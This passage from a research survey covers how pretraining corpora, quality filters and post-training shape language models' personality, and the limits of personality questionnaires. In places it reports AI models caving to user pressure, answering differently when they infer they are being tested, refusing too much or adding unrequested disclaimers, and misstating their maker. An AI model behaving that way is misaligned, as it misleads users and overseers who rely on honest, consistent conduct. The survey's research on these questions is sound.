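Post-training can also produce dispositions that resist later training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5 percent of a reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1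 points higher on average. In a separate run where the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

The researchers then trained the first model and its comparison model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model with the added conversations deteriorated less, whereas in Ji and colleagues' experiments more positive training led to a faster decline. The variety of the training data may explain the difference. The OpenAI conversations covered fifteen traits in twelve fields, and Huang and colleagues found weaker rebound after varied training. Nobody has tested this explanation across the two setups, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say the source of the added resistance still needs to be isolated.

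## What pretraining corpora contain

In the mixture formula, the character a base model is most likely to write as depends partly on each persona's share of the corpus. Nobody has counted the personas in a corpus of trillions of tokens, but researchers have counted types of web page. Page type is a rough substitute for persona because a personal blog and a research paper usually differ in voice as well as subject.

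### The web by format

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. Developers used to assemble corpora from named sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and collections of books, so the list of sources gave some idea of the contents. A corpus taken from a single crawl has no such list. To categorize the pages in such a corpus, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) defined 24 topics and 24 formats in *Organize the Web*, where a format is the style, purpose and origin of a page. They used a large language model to label a sample of pages, then trained a small classifier on those labels to sort a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

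They then applied two popular quality filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and kept the top-scoring 15 percent of the text each time. The table shows the percentage of the corpus in each of the formats most relevant here.

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
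| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Essays, memoirs and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

The first column covers web text after the researchers removed duplicates and obvious junk. Personal blogs are by far the largest format, while academic writing and fiction are both small.

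The FineWeb-Edu filter roughly halves the share of comment sections and quadruples that of encyclopedia-style articles. The DCLM filter increases the share of comment sections by half and nearly triples that of creative writing. DCLM keeps about 43 percent of the creative writing in the unfiltered data and less than 4 percent of the product pages. Small differences in the table may be noise, because the small classifier's format labels differed from the large model's on about 8 percent of pages even where the large model assigned a format with high confidence.

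### Text with a point of view

A format label doesn't show whether anyone in the text thinks or feels anything. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, studied this in Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens. They scored about 13 million three-sentence passages on features such as "focalization", which is how far a passage presents events through one character's perceptions. The scale runs from 1 (purely external description) to 5. People rated 400 passages, a language model rated another 25,000, and small classifiers trained on the model's ratings scored the rest.

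Scores for perspective, emotion, thought, conflict and personal change clustered near 1, even though the researchers had oversampled narrative. Most web text seems to describe things from the outside. Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, scored high on focalization and conflict but were vague about when things happened. Wikipedia had the opposite profile. Among formats, creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections scored high on focalization.

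Johnson and colleagues used the same format labels as Wettig and colleagues, so the two sets of results can be combined. The four formats richest in personal perspective make up 35 percent of the corpus before filtering, 22 percent after FineWeb-Edu filtering and 45 percent after DCLM filtering. Two developers who start from the same crawl could therefore end up with shares of this text that differ by a factor of two.

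This calculation is rough, because narrative features vary almost as much among documents of the same format as they do across the whole sample. For example, a filter might keep more comment sections but only the calm, explanatory ones. Johnson and colleagues also did not test whether the amount of narrative in a corpus changes how a model behaves.

### How a quality filter selects a voice

A quality filter is a small model that scores every page, so that developers can keep the pages above some cutoff. The DCLM filter, from *DataComp-LM* (2024), is a very simple one. Its developers collected 200,000 examples of text they wanted and 200,000 random web pages, then trained a classifier to tell the two apart. In effect, the classifier has a weight for each word and each pair of neighboring words, and computes

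P(wanted | page) = 1 / (1 + exp(−average weight)).

Words that are more common in the wanted examples have positive weights, so a page with many of them gets a high score.

Half of the wanted examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of requests and assistant replies. The rest were questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its most upvoted answer. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the developers did not use Wikipedia or books, the usual examples of good text.

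*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise a page's DCLM score the most. They include "Why", "Answer:", "Additionally", "assistant.", "AI" and "Edit:", which Reddit users write when they amend a post. None of these words is evidence that a page is accurate. An explanation of the tides that opens with "Why" and continues with "Additionally" will tend to score higher than an equally accurate one that uses neither word. The filter therefore selects pages written like helpful answers, along with whatever facts they contain.

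FineWeb-Edu selects pages for their educational value. Llama 3 70B, a chat model from Meta, rated pages from 0 to 5, and a model of 110 million parameters learned to reproduce the ratings. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on the Swiss model of that name, the looser version of the filter keeps about a third of pages and the stricter one about a tenth. In Wettig and colleagues' corpus, the filter raised the share of science and technology from 4.1 to 15.8 percent and cut entertainment from 8.1 to 1.6 percent.

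Changes in format and topic account for only part of the filters' effect. Wettig and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters on randomly chosen pages that matched the mix of topics and formats in each filter's output. This reproduced 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark gain but only 35 percent of DCLM's, so most of DCLM's benefit must come from which pages it keeps within each category. Wettig and colleagues suggest that spelling and factual errors may play a part, and judging by the word list, style may too. If style does play a part, the DCLM filter changes the voices in a corpus more than the format table shows.

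For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues followed the DCLM recipe and added two collections of chatbot conversations to the wanted examples. They used the scores to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat. They kept chat data out of the main pretraining stage but favored web pages that resemble it. The mixture formula predicts that this should make a helpful explainer easier to bring out of the base model, but none of these papers tests that prediction.

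### The published mixtures

OLMo 3's web data began as 252.6 billion documents. Simple filters for spam, repetition and non-English text removed 85 percent of them, and deduplication removed three quarters of the rest. After quality filtering and mixing, about 3.2 billion documents remained, or about one in 80.

The next table compares the main pretraining stage of four open models, in percentages of tokens. The figures for SmolLM3 and Stanford's Marin come from *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026). Apertus's developers list the tokens available at each stage but not the proportions they used, so the Apertus row shows shares of the tokens available for the first stage.

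| Model | Web text | Code | Mathematics | Other prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 76.1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 13.6 academic PDFs, 0.04 Wikipedia and Wikibooks |
| SmolLM3 | 79.8 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 5.2, not broken down |
| Marin | 92.6 | 6.1 | 1.3 | none |
| Apertus | 96.9 | 2.7 | 0.4 | about 0.02, mostly books |

OLMo 3's corpus stands out for its academic PDFs and SmolLM3's for its code. Books have almost disappeared as a separate source. The books in Apertus's corpus are passages from Project Gutenberg that the developers inserted, some up to 128 times, to study how models memorize text. These models therefore get most of their fiction from stories people have posted online.

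The web column doesn't show the large differences in language between the corpora, or which quality filters the developers used. About 41 percent of Apertus's first-stage pool is multilingual text, whereas OLMo 3's developers kept only English pages. Marin uses DCLM's text, and SmolLM3 combines several filtered collections. Apertus starts with FineWeb-Edu and later switches to DCLM-Edu, which consists of pages that passed both the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters.

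Apertus's developers also removed text for reasons other than quality. They dropped sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, which removed about 8 percent of the English tokens. They trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and discarded the 5 percent of documents in each language that scored as most toxic. This should remove some of the most hostile text, but they did not apply the toxicity filter to the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu text, which they considered already filtered.

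Proportions also change during training. For Apertus's last stage, the developers add Wikipedia, translations and instruction data, and code makes up about 8 percent of the available text, three times its share in the first stage.

### Mixtures tuned for benchmarks

Developers choose these mixtures mainly to raise benchmark scores. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of only 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture. They measured how well each model predicted the answers to a set of test questions, then fitted a formula for each task to estimate the score from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, while limiting how often any source could repeat. The tasks cover mathematics, code and question answering, and none measures a model's values or temperament.

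Optimizing for different benchmarks can produce very different corpora. Wettig and colleagues ran a similar search for two benchmarks. For MMLU, a set of exam questions, the mixture predicted to do best had 16.8 percent academic writing, up from 2.7. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, academic writing fell to 1.9 percent, while tutorials rose from 3.6 to 20.2 percent and personal blogs reached 31.5. Optimizing for both tests kept the academic writing and tutorials but cut creative writing to 0.3 percent and user reviews to almost nothing.

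Developers may choose data sources based on small gains in accuracy. Apertus's developers tested new sources on a model of 1.5 billion parameters by replacing 30 percent of its mixture late in training. DCLM-Edu did best, raising average accuracy from 44.7 to 45.4 percent, and became the main English source for the last two stages. The developers changed much of the text for a gain of less than one point, and they did not have to check how this affected the model's character.

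Most leading companies do not publish their data mixtures, and research institutions rarely do either (Peng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025, *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*). Meta disclosed that it had reduced the share of arts and entertainment text for Llama 3.1 but did not give the weights. Peng and colleagues found that cutting entertainment text improved their own model's average benchmark performance by 1.09 percent, which may explain Meta's choice. Outsiders can sometimes roughly infer a private mixture from the rules a model uses to split text into tokens, but they cannot say how much forum text or fiction went into the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

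### Text written by other models

Developers also add text written by language models. One common method is to have a model rephrase web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the Nemotron-CC corpus rephrased two trillion tokens this way. The paper's own dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens.

Niklaus and colleagues compared kinds of rephrasing by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on half rephrased and half original text, then averaging their scores on twelve benchmarks. Ordinary web text from DCLM gave 13.8. Rewriting pages as mathematics problems gave 15.3, as tables 14.8, as FAQs 14.5 and as tutorials 14.3. Paraphrasing pages in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.1 and rewriting them in the original author's voice gave 13.7, so neither improved on the DCLM text.

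A developer who follows these results will choose formats that remove the original author's voice. When a model turns a blogger's account of a failed repair into a list of questions and answers, it may keep much of the information but loses the blogger's temper. The new voice comes from the rewriting model, which can be small, since a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters produced text at least as useful as one with 27 billion.

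Chatbot text also enters corpora unintentionally, because people publish it on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by using pages from before 2022. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 27.5 percent on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6 percent on the most central ones. It was also higher on English pages than on pages in other languages.

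These figures count pages, not tokens, and describe the crawl before any quality filter. OLMo 3's web data ends in December 2024, when the share was about 11 percent, based on the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report. Its corpus also includes crawls from earlier years, which would lower the share. Filtering might raise it, since a classifier trained on assistant replies will probably score other assistant replies highly, but these studies did not measure this.

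One possible symptom is a model that names the wrong developer as its maker. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 leading models claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI. It attributed this to contaminated training data. However, these were not base models, so the mistaken identity could have come from chatbot text on the web or from fine-tuning replies like those the Allen Institute removed for OLMo 3 Think. Asking base models the same question would help distinguish these sources, but there seems to be no published count for recent ones.

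## Personality tests on base models, and how far post-training moves the scores

If a corpus makes some characters more likely than others, this should affect how a base model describes itself. Researchers have looked for this effect with personality questionnaires, most of them written for people. They need a way to get a base model to answer the questions and a way to tell whether its answers mean anything.

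### The Big Five and its questionnaires

Most of these studies use the Big Five, a set of traits that psychologists derived from the words people use to describe one another:

- Openness: curious and inventive, as against cautious and conventional.
- Conscientiousness: organized and dutiful, as against careless.
- Extraversion: sociable and energetic, as against reserved.
- Agreeableness: trusting and generous, as against antagonistic.
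- Neuroticism: anxious and easily upset, as against calm. Some papers reverse this trait and call it emotional stability.

A typical questionnaire lists statements such as "I am the life of the party", and the respondent rates how accurately each one describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. A trait's score is the average over its statements. Some statements count in reverse, so agreeing with "I don't talk a lot" lowers the extraversion score. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 statements and the IPIP-NEO has 300. The Machine Personality Inventory (MPI) turns statements from the same public pool as the IPIP-NEO into multiple-choice questions for language models.

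Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, argued that such statements suit language models badly. When they let eight chat models reply freely, the models refused about half of the BFI, often explaining that an AI has no personal traits. Their alternative, TRAIT, has 8,000 questions about concrete situations, and the same models refused only about 3 percent of them. In one question, a person who walks to clear their head finds that inviting friends has made the walks sociable instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four options suit an extravert and two an introvert. A model's score for a trait is the percentage of that trait's questions on which it picks an option typical of someone high in the trait. TRAIT also covers the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

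### Getting an answer from a base model

In the most common method, which doesn't require the model to write anything, the researcher presents a question with lettered options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and records the log probability of each letter as the next token. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all the letters gives a distribution over the answers.

Comparing the probabilities a model gives to answer letters measures its preference between the letters, which may have little to do with the answers they stand for. Suppose a model always gives A a probability of 70 percent and B 30 percent. It looks extraverted if A means "talkative" and introverted if A means "quiet". Averaging over both orders gives each answer 50 percent, which shows that the model has no preference between the answers.

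In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. All the models leaned toward the answer labeled A, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. When the researchers averaged over the possible answer orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question. Personality questions could turn out differently, because the census questions concerned matters such as sex and health insurance, where there is no obvious reason for a base model to favor one answer.

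Scoring by answer letter also causes a problem in chat models, which may give one letter the highest probability and then write an answer that matches another, or refuse. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the most probable first letter badly misrepresents what such models write, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found that their written answers are more stable than the letters when the question's format changes. Comparing base and chat models by letter may therefore misjudge the chat model, but the base model may not produce usable written answers.

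A second method has the model complete a description of itself. Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, changed "I am the life of the party" to "I am {blank} the life of the party" and compared the probabilities of the whole sentence with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always" in the blank. This suits a text predictor better than a multiple-choice form. However, common words tend to get higher probabilities whatever the statement, and some combinations produce confusing double negatives such as "I never don't like to draw attention to myself". Researchers can also leave the ending open, as in *The Assistant Axis*, where base models complete sentences about their purpose and traits. But "I" in a base model's text could refer to anyone, so the answer describes whichever narrator the opening words suggest.

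Researchers can also have the model continue a story about a third person, as in the sample where base Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a man write a lukewarm reference for a rival. This is the most natural task for a base model. The continuation shows what the model predicts a certain kind of person would do in a certain kind of story, so the answer may depend more on the plot than on any general leaning in the model.

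The last method is to let the model write freely and score the text. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula, 2022) used questionnaire statements as prompts, collected 30 continuations of each, and had a classifier rate them for each trait. More recent work often uses a chat model as the judge. For example, *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) uses GPT-4.

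A free-text reply reveals more than a multiple-choice letter, but base models' replies don't always make sense. Given "I don't talk a lot", GPT-2 once continued with a wish to "make sure I be able to talk a lot". GPT-2's scores also changed when the classifier scoring its replies read only the first sentence of each. Sampling settings affect scores too. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) found in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* that six chat models scored as more neurotic when sampling was less random.

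### What random answers look like

A score means little without knowing what a model with no preferences would get. Suppose it picks each answer from 1 to 5 with probability 1/5. Then

mean = (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/5 = 3,

variance = (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2,

and the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. A base model whose answers have roughly this mean and spread has shown no measurable personality.

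The spread for a single answer shrinks to √(2/*k*) for a trait score that averages *k* independent answers. That is about 0.47 for a typical BFI trait, with nine statements, and 0.18 for an IPIP-NEO trait, with 60. On TRAIT, random choice gives an average score of 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points over a trait's 1,000 questions.

Both the mean and the spread of a model's scores need checking. If half of a trait's statements are reverse-scored, a model that always answers 3 and a model that always answers 5 both average 3, but the first has a spread of zero and the second has a spread of 2.

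Comparison with random answers weakens one of the earliest results. Caron and Srivastava tested GPT-2 and BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and compared their scores with those of about a million people. Every score was within 26 percentile points of the human median, and they suggested that the training text had passed on the population's traits to some extent. Each trait is scored from 0 to 40 using ten statements, so random answers would average 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The models' ten scores range from 18 to 29, all within about two standard deviations of 20. Nine are above 20, which would be unlikely by chance, but Caron and Srivastava note that the answer words are not equally common in the training text, which could bias the scores.

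Their results on context are more convincing. They put a single statement such as "I am never the life of the party" before the questionnaire and checked whether the trait score changed as the statement implied. For a typical statement, the correlation between the expected and actual changes was above 0.8 in both models. A base model's score therefore depends partly on the text before the questionnaire.

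Karra and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a sample of WebText, the web pages OpenAI trained it on. A personality classifier gave GPT-2's unprompted text nearly the same spread of trait scores as the WebText sample. The scores differed much more when GPT-2 responded to questionnaire prompts, especially on extraversion. The researchers considered the prompted scores a better guide to the model's personality because most of WebText is factual. But the prompts themselves express personality traits. After "I am full of ideas", GPT-2 wrote that it was "also a very creative person", which may show only that it can stay on topic.

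### Whether base models answer consistently

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of base models against chat models on standard questionnaires, published as *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* and since revised to include models as recent as GPT-4o. They gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, and read the log probabilities for each point on the scale. Each model answered as 1,250 "profiles", which combined 50 short biographies (one describes someone who blogs about saltwater aquariums and is allergic to peanuts) with variations in the instructions.

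To measure consistency, they used Cronbach's α, among other statistics. For a trait with *k* statements,

α = k/(k − 1) · (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of their total).

If the answers are independent, the variance of the total equals the sum of the variances of the individual answers, and α is zero. If profiles that agree with one extraverted statement also agree with the others, the total varies much more and α approaches 1. Psychologists usually want an α of at least 0.7.

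For Llama 2 7B, α was between 0.03 and 0.05 in the base version, close to what independent answers would give, and between 0.76 and 0.85 in the chat version. For Llama 2 70B, α was between −0.63 and 0.07 before post-training and between 0.81 and 0.93 after it. The base models' scores for the same trait also differed between the two questionnaires, with an average correlation of 0.00 for the base Llama 2 70B, compared with about 0.8 for its chat version. Post-training doesn't guarantee consistency, though, since α for Mistral 7B Instruct was only 0.29 to 0.53.

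Google's PaLM 62B, another base model, failed in a different way. Its scores were nearly the same for every profile, which is what Serapio-García and colleagues mean by "nearly uniform". On each BFI trait, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were identical, whereas random answers would have put the 25th and 75th about 0.3 points either side of the median. PaLM seems to have given much the same answers whatever the biography, as a model would if it strongly favoured particular numbers.

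A weakness of α here is that it is high only if the profiles differ, so a model with one firm personality that ignored the biographies would also score badly. The test mainly measures whether a model can play an assigned person consistently, which is closer to following instructions than to having a disposition of its own. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the abilities behind instruction following also produce the better results.

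### How far the scores move

Lee and colleagues tested base models and their chat versions on TRAIT with three prompt wordings. The table shows the average percentage of "high" answers before and after post-training.

| Model | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.2 → 60.4 | 55.1 → 47.2 | 53.2 → 76.2 | 33.9 → 38.9 | 48.1 → 21.4 |
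| Llama 3 8B | 74.9 → 57.7 | 48.4 → 34.6 | 71.5 → 76.6 | 21.7 → 35.8 | 16.9 → 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.6 → 49.3 | 41.3 → 31.7 | 73.8 → 72.4 | 18.2 → 35.6 | 11.9 → 6.9 |
| OLMo 7B | 56.7 → 62.1 | 56.1 → 44.5 | 55.7 → 66.7 | 40.2 → 33.2 | 60.1 → 39.2 |

At least some base models lean clearly one way on this test. Mistral 7B is far from chance, scoring 74 percent on agreeableness and 12 percent on psychopathy. OLMo 7B, a 2024 ancestor of OLMo 3, scores within about 10 points of chance on every trait, and its agreeableness score varies from 48 to 65 percent with the wording of the prompt.

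This seems to conflict with the nearly uniform answers in the census study, but the scoring may explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues average each option's probability over two orderings of the options, then count only the most likely option. TRAIT scores therefore reflect how consistent a preference is across questions, but not how strong it is. A model that gave 25.5 percent to each "high" option and 24.5 percent to each "low" one on every question would score 100 despite having almost no preference.

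To separate the effects of the post-training stages, Lee and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with two versions of Tülu 2, which the Allen Institute built on it. With their first prompt wording, supervised fine-tuning raised agreeableness by 22.9 points and lowered psychopathy by 49.8, while DPO changed no trait by more than 2.7. They then used a classifier to label the fine-tuning data for each trait. For seven of the eight traits, the score moved toward whichever label, "high" or "low", was more common.

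The results don't fully support the conclusion that preference training has only a marginal effect. In another model family, SFT raised Mistral 7B's neuroticism score by about 5 points, and DPO then raised it by another 17. The size of a change also depends on the prompt's wording. The 50-point fall in psychopathy after Tülu 2's fine-tuning shrinks to 32 points with the second prompt and 24 with the third.

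In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the BFI to six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and their chat versions, with 27 runs per statement. They reported that the chat versions scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one lower on neuroticism. The directions are more reliable than the sizes, which appear to come from a regression that uses trait scores to predict whether a model has had post-training. Its coefficient for openness, 1.48, means that a model scoring one standard deviation higher on openness has about 4.4 times the odds of being a chat model. It doesn't measure how far openness moved.

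The directions also depend on the questionnaire:

| Trait | BFI and IPIP-NEO, Llama 2 and Mixtral | BFI, six model pairs | TRAIT, four model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | up | up | down in 3 of 4 |
| Conscientiousness | up | no clear change | mostly up |
| Extraversion | up | no clear change | down in all 4 |
| Agreeableness | up | up | up in 3 of 4 |
| Neuroticism | down | down | up in 3 of 4 |

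Only agreeableness moves clearly in the same direction in all three columns. The columns cover different model pairs, but Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B appear in both the second and third, so the choice of models probably doesn't fully explain the differences. The tests also measure different things. On the BFI, the model rates whether it is original and full of ideas, and a chat model trained to present itself well may tend to agree. TRAIT questions are about what someone should do at a country fair or after an argument, and a cautious assistant may recommend the quieter, more familiar option. Post-training can move self-description and advice in opposite directions.

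### A new personality or a readable one

These results could mean that post-training creates a personality where there was none. The near-zero consistency of the base Llama 2 models supports this, as do the large changes after fine-tuning, which match the fine-tuning data. The results could also mean that the base model already had leanings, but the questionnaire couldn't detect them until the model had learned to answer questions.

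In Han and colleagues' experiment, the chat versions' Big Five scores varied about 40 percent less across repeated runs than the base models'. Chat training could have caused this drop by giving the models a personality or by stopping them from answering at random.

Other evidence suggests that base models have some latent structure. In the same experiment, base models that scored higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness also scored higher on a separate questionnaire about self-control, as people do. Random answers wouldn't produce that pattern. Work on internal states also supports this. *The Assistant Axis* took the direction that marks the assistant character in chat models and added it to the base versions, which then tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that a direction for humor taken from OLMo 3's base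 model made its fine-tuned version more humorous. Both results concern what base models can express rather than what they do by default.

If the second reading is right, differences between base models should survive post-training. Lee and colleagues' scores allow a rough check. The models' ranking on psychopathy is the same before and after post-training, with OLMo highest, then Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The ranking on extraversion stays nearly the same. The ranking on openness almost reverses, and OLMo goes from the lowest score of the four base models to the highest of the four chat models. Neither reading fits every trait, and four families with four different kinds of post-training are too few to decide between them.

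Ability may also explain some of the differences. On many TRAIT questions the manipulative or careless option is simply bad advice, and a more capable model is less likely to choose it. Across a handful of models, Lee and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between some benchmark scores and agreeableness or conscientiousness. OLMo 7B's high psychopathy score may therefore reflect poor judgment about which option is sensible. This matters for studies that use such tests to compare training data, because a change of corpus can alter a model's ability along with its character. Tice and colleagues made such comparisons by giving TRAIT to their base models in six formats, and *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) did so using Big Five scores after continued pretraining on different subjects.

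### Whether self-reports predict behavior

Even a consistent score may describe only how a model fills in questionnaires. Han and colleagues compared the questionnaire scores of 12 chat models with their behavior on tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a set of moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer. Only about 24 percent of the links between trait scores and task behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but barely changed how often it gave in to the user.

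Broad traits only weakly predict particular actions in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2. Several of the same researchers therefore ran a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compared the Big Five with questions about the exact behavior in the task, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior on the tasks for risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, about as strong as the link in people. Only one of the 88 Big Five correlations was significant in the expected direction, when chance alone would give about two.

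Much of the success with specific questions came from asking them in the same conversation as the task. A model that has just written that it will be careful is continuing a text about a careful player. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link between answers and behavior disappeared for sycophancy but survived for implicit bias, where the models behaved almost identically each time. Separate conversations are the relevant test for predicting what a deployed model will do.

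Questionnaires written for humans may also measure the wrong things. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 statements about habits that chat models have, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The models' answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies was only 0.09. Verbosity was the main exception, at 0.40. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that self-reports from 25 models were poor predictors of their choices, even in scenarios derived directly from the questionnaire statements.

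Models' descriptions of themselves do partly match their behavior. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered questions about how they usually behave when carrying out everyday tasks. They correctly named their most common behavior 50.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Serapio-García and colleagues also found that prompting a model toward a trait changed both its test scores and the social media posts it wrote. But writing posts in a given tone is much closer to what a questionnaire measures than resisting a user's pressure is.

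Post-training may widen the gap between a model's test scores and its behavior by teaching it what a good assistant sounds like. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that Salecha and colleagues found models give more socially desirable answers when they can infer that they are being tested. This could explain some of the rise in BFI agreeableness scores without any change in how agreeably models treat users.

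All these comparisons with behavior used chat models. We have even less reason to expect a base model's scores to match its behavior, because a questionnaire and a request for help may bring out different characters.

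## Experiments that vary forum text, code, books and academic writing

To test how forum posts or fiction affect a model's character, an experiment has to change one kind of text and keep the rest of the training the same. Comparing Llama with OLMo can't isolate these effects because their corpora differ in too many ways at once. Researchers have run controlled experiments several times with toxic text, and they provide causal evidence that it changes what a base model writes. The evidence on code, books and academic writing is much weaker, and comes mainly from one study with small, noisy differences and from impressions of models trained only on old books.

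### Eleven versions of Llama 3

*Experiences Build Characters*, from March 2026, is the most direct attempt to link genres to traits. The researchers took the base version of Llama 3 8B and continued its pretraining on parts of the Pile, an open corpus assembled from named sources. They made eleven versions, each trained on one to three sources, with GPT-5 suggesting the combinations. They used about 68.6 million tokens per corpus, the size of the smallest source, Project Gutenberg. OLMo 3's pretraining used about 86,000 times as many tokens.

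They then gave each version the 1,000-item form of the MPI, the multiple-choice Big Five test. The table shows the base model and seven of the eleven versions.

| Added text | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions and answers) and GitHub (code) | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
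| Hacker News (technology forum) and GitHub | 2.93 | 3.13 | 2.91 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Project Gutenberg | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.75 |
| Project Gutenberg and Wikipedia | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.06 |
| FreeLaw (US court opinions) | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) and Wikipedia | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.15 |
| Scientific preprints and mathematics | 2.95 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 2.98 |

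At face value, programming forums and code made the model more reserved and less agreeable, old books made it calmer, court opinions made it less imaginative, and medical papers with an encyclopedia made it more conscientious.

The researchers attribute these changes to style. In a sample of 200,000 tokens from each corpus, they measured the share of sentences that are commands, the variety of the vocabulary, the average sentence length and how much sentiment varies between sentences. They also measured "detachment", which is high when a text uses "it" and "they" more than "I", "we" and "you".

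The researchers often explain a model's personality scores by combining two features of its training text. They think mathematical writing makes a model agreeable because its frequent use of "we" presents reasoning as a joint activity. Stack Exchange and GitHub text is also full of "I" and "you", but people there are often correcting each other, and the model trained on it scored low on agreeableness. In their view, long sentences make a model conscientious only if the vocabulary is repetitive, as in a mixture of court opinions and philosophy papers, where the model scored 3.30.

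### How much of this is noise

The unmodified Llama 3 averages between 3.07 and 3.33 on the five traits, with standard deviations from 1.32 to 1.44. Random answering would give similar results, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), who introduced the MPI in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, count a score as a clear sign of personality only if it is far from 3 and the answers vary little (the standard deviation among people is about 1). By this standard, the base model had hardly any measurable personality to change.

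The test has 989 statements, or about 198 per trait if the traits have equal numbers. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is

√((σ₁² + σ₂²)/198) ≈ 0.13,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their answers. Eleven versions and five traits give 55 comparisons with the base model, and about two thirds of the differences are smaller than two standard errors. The fall in neuroticism after Gutenberg, from 3.14 to 2.75, is three standard errors. The falls in extraversion after the two GitHub mixtures are slightly larger, at 0.42 points each.

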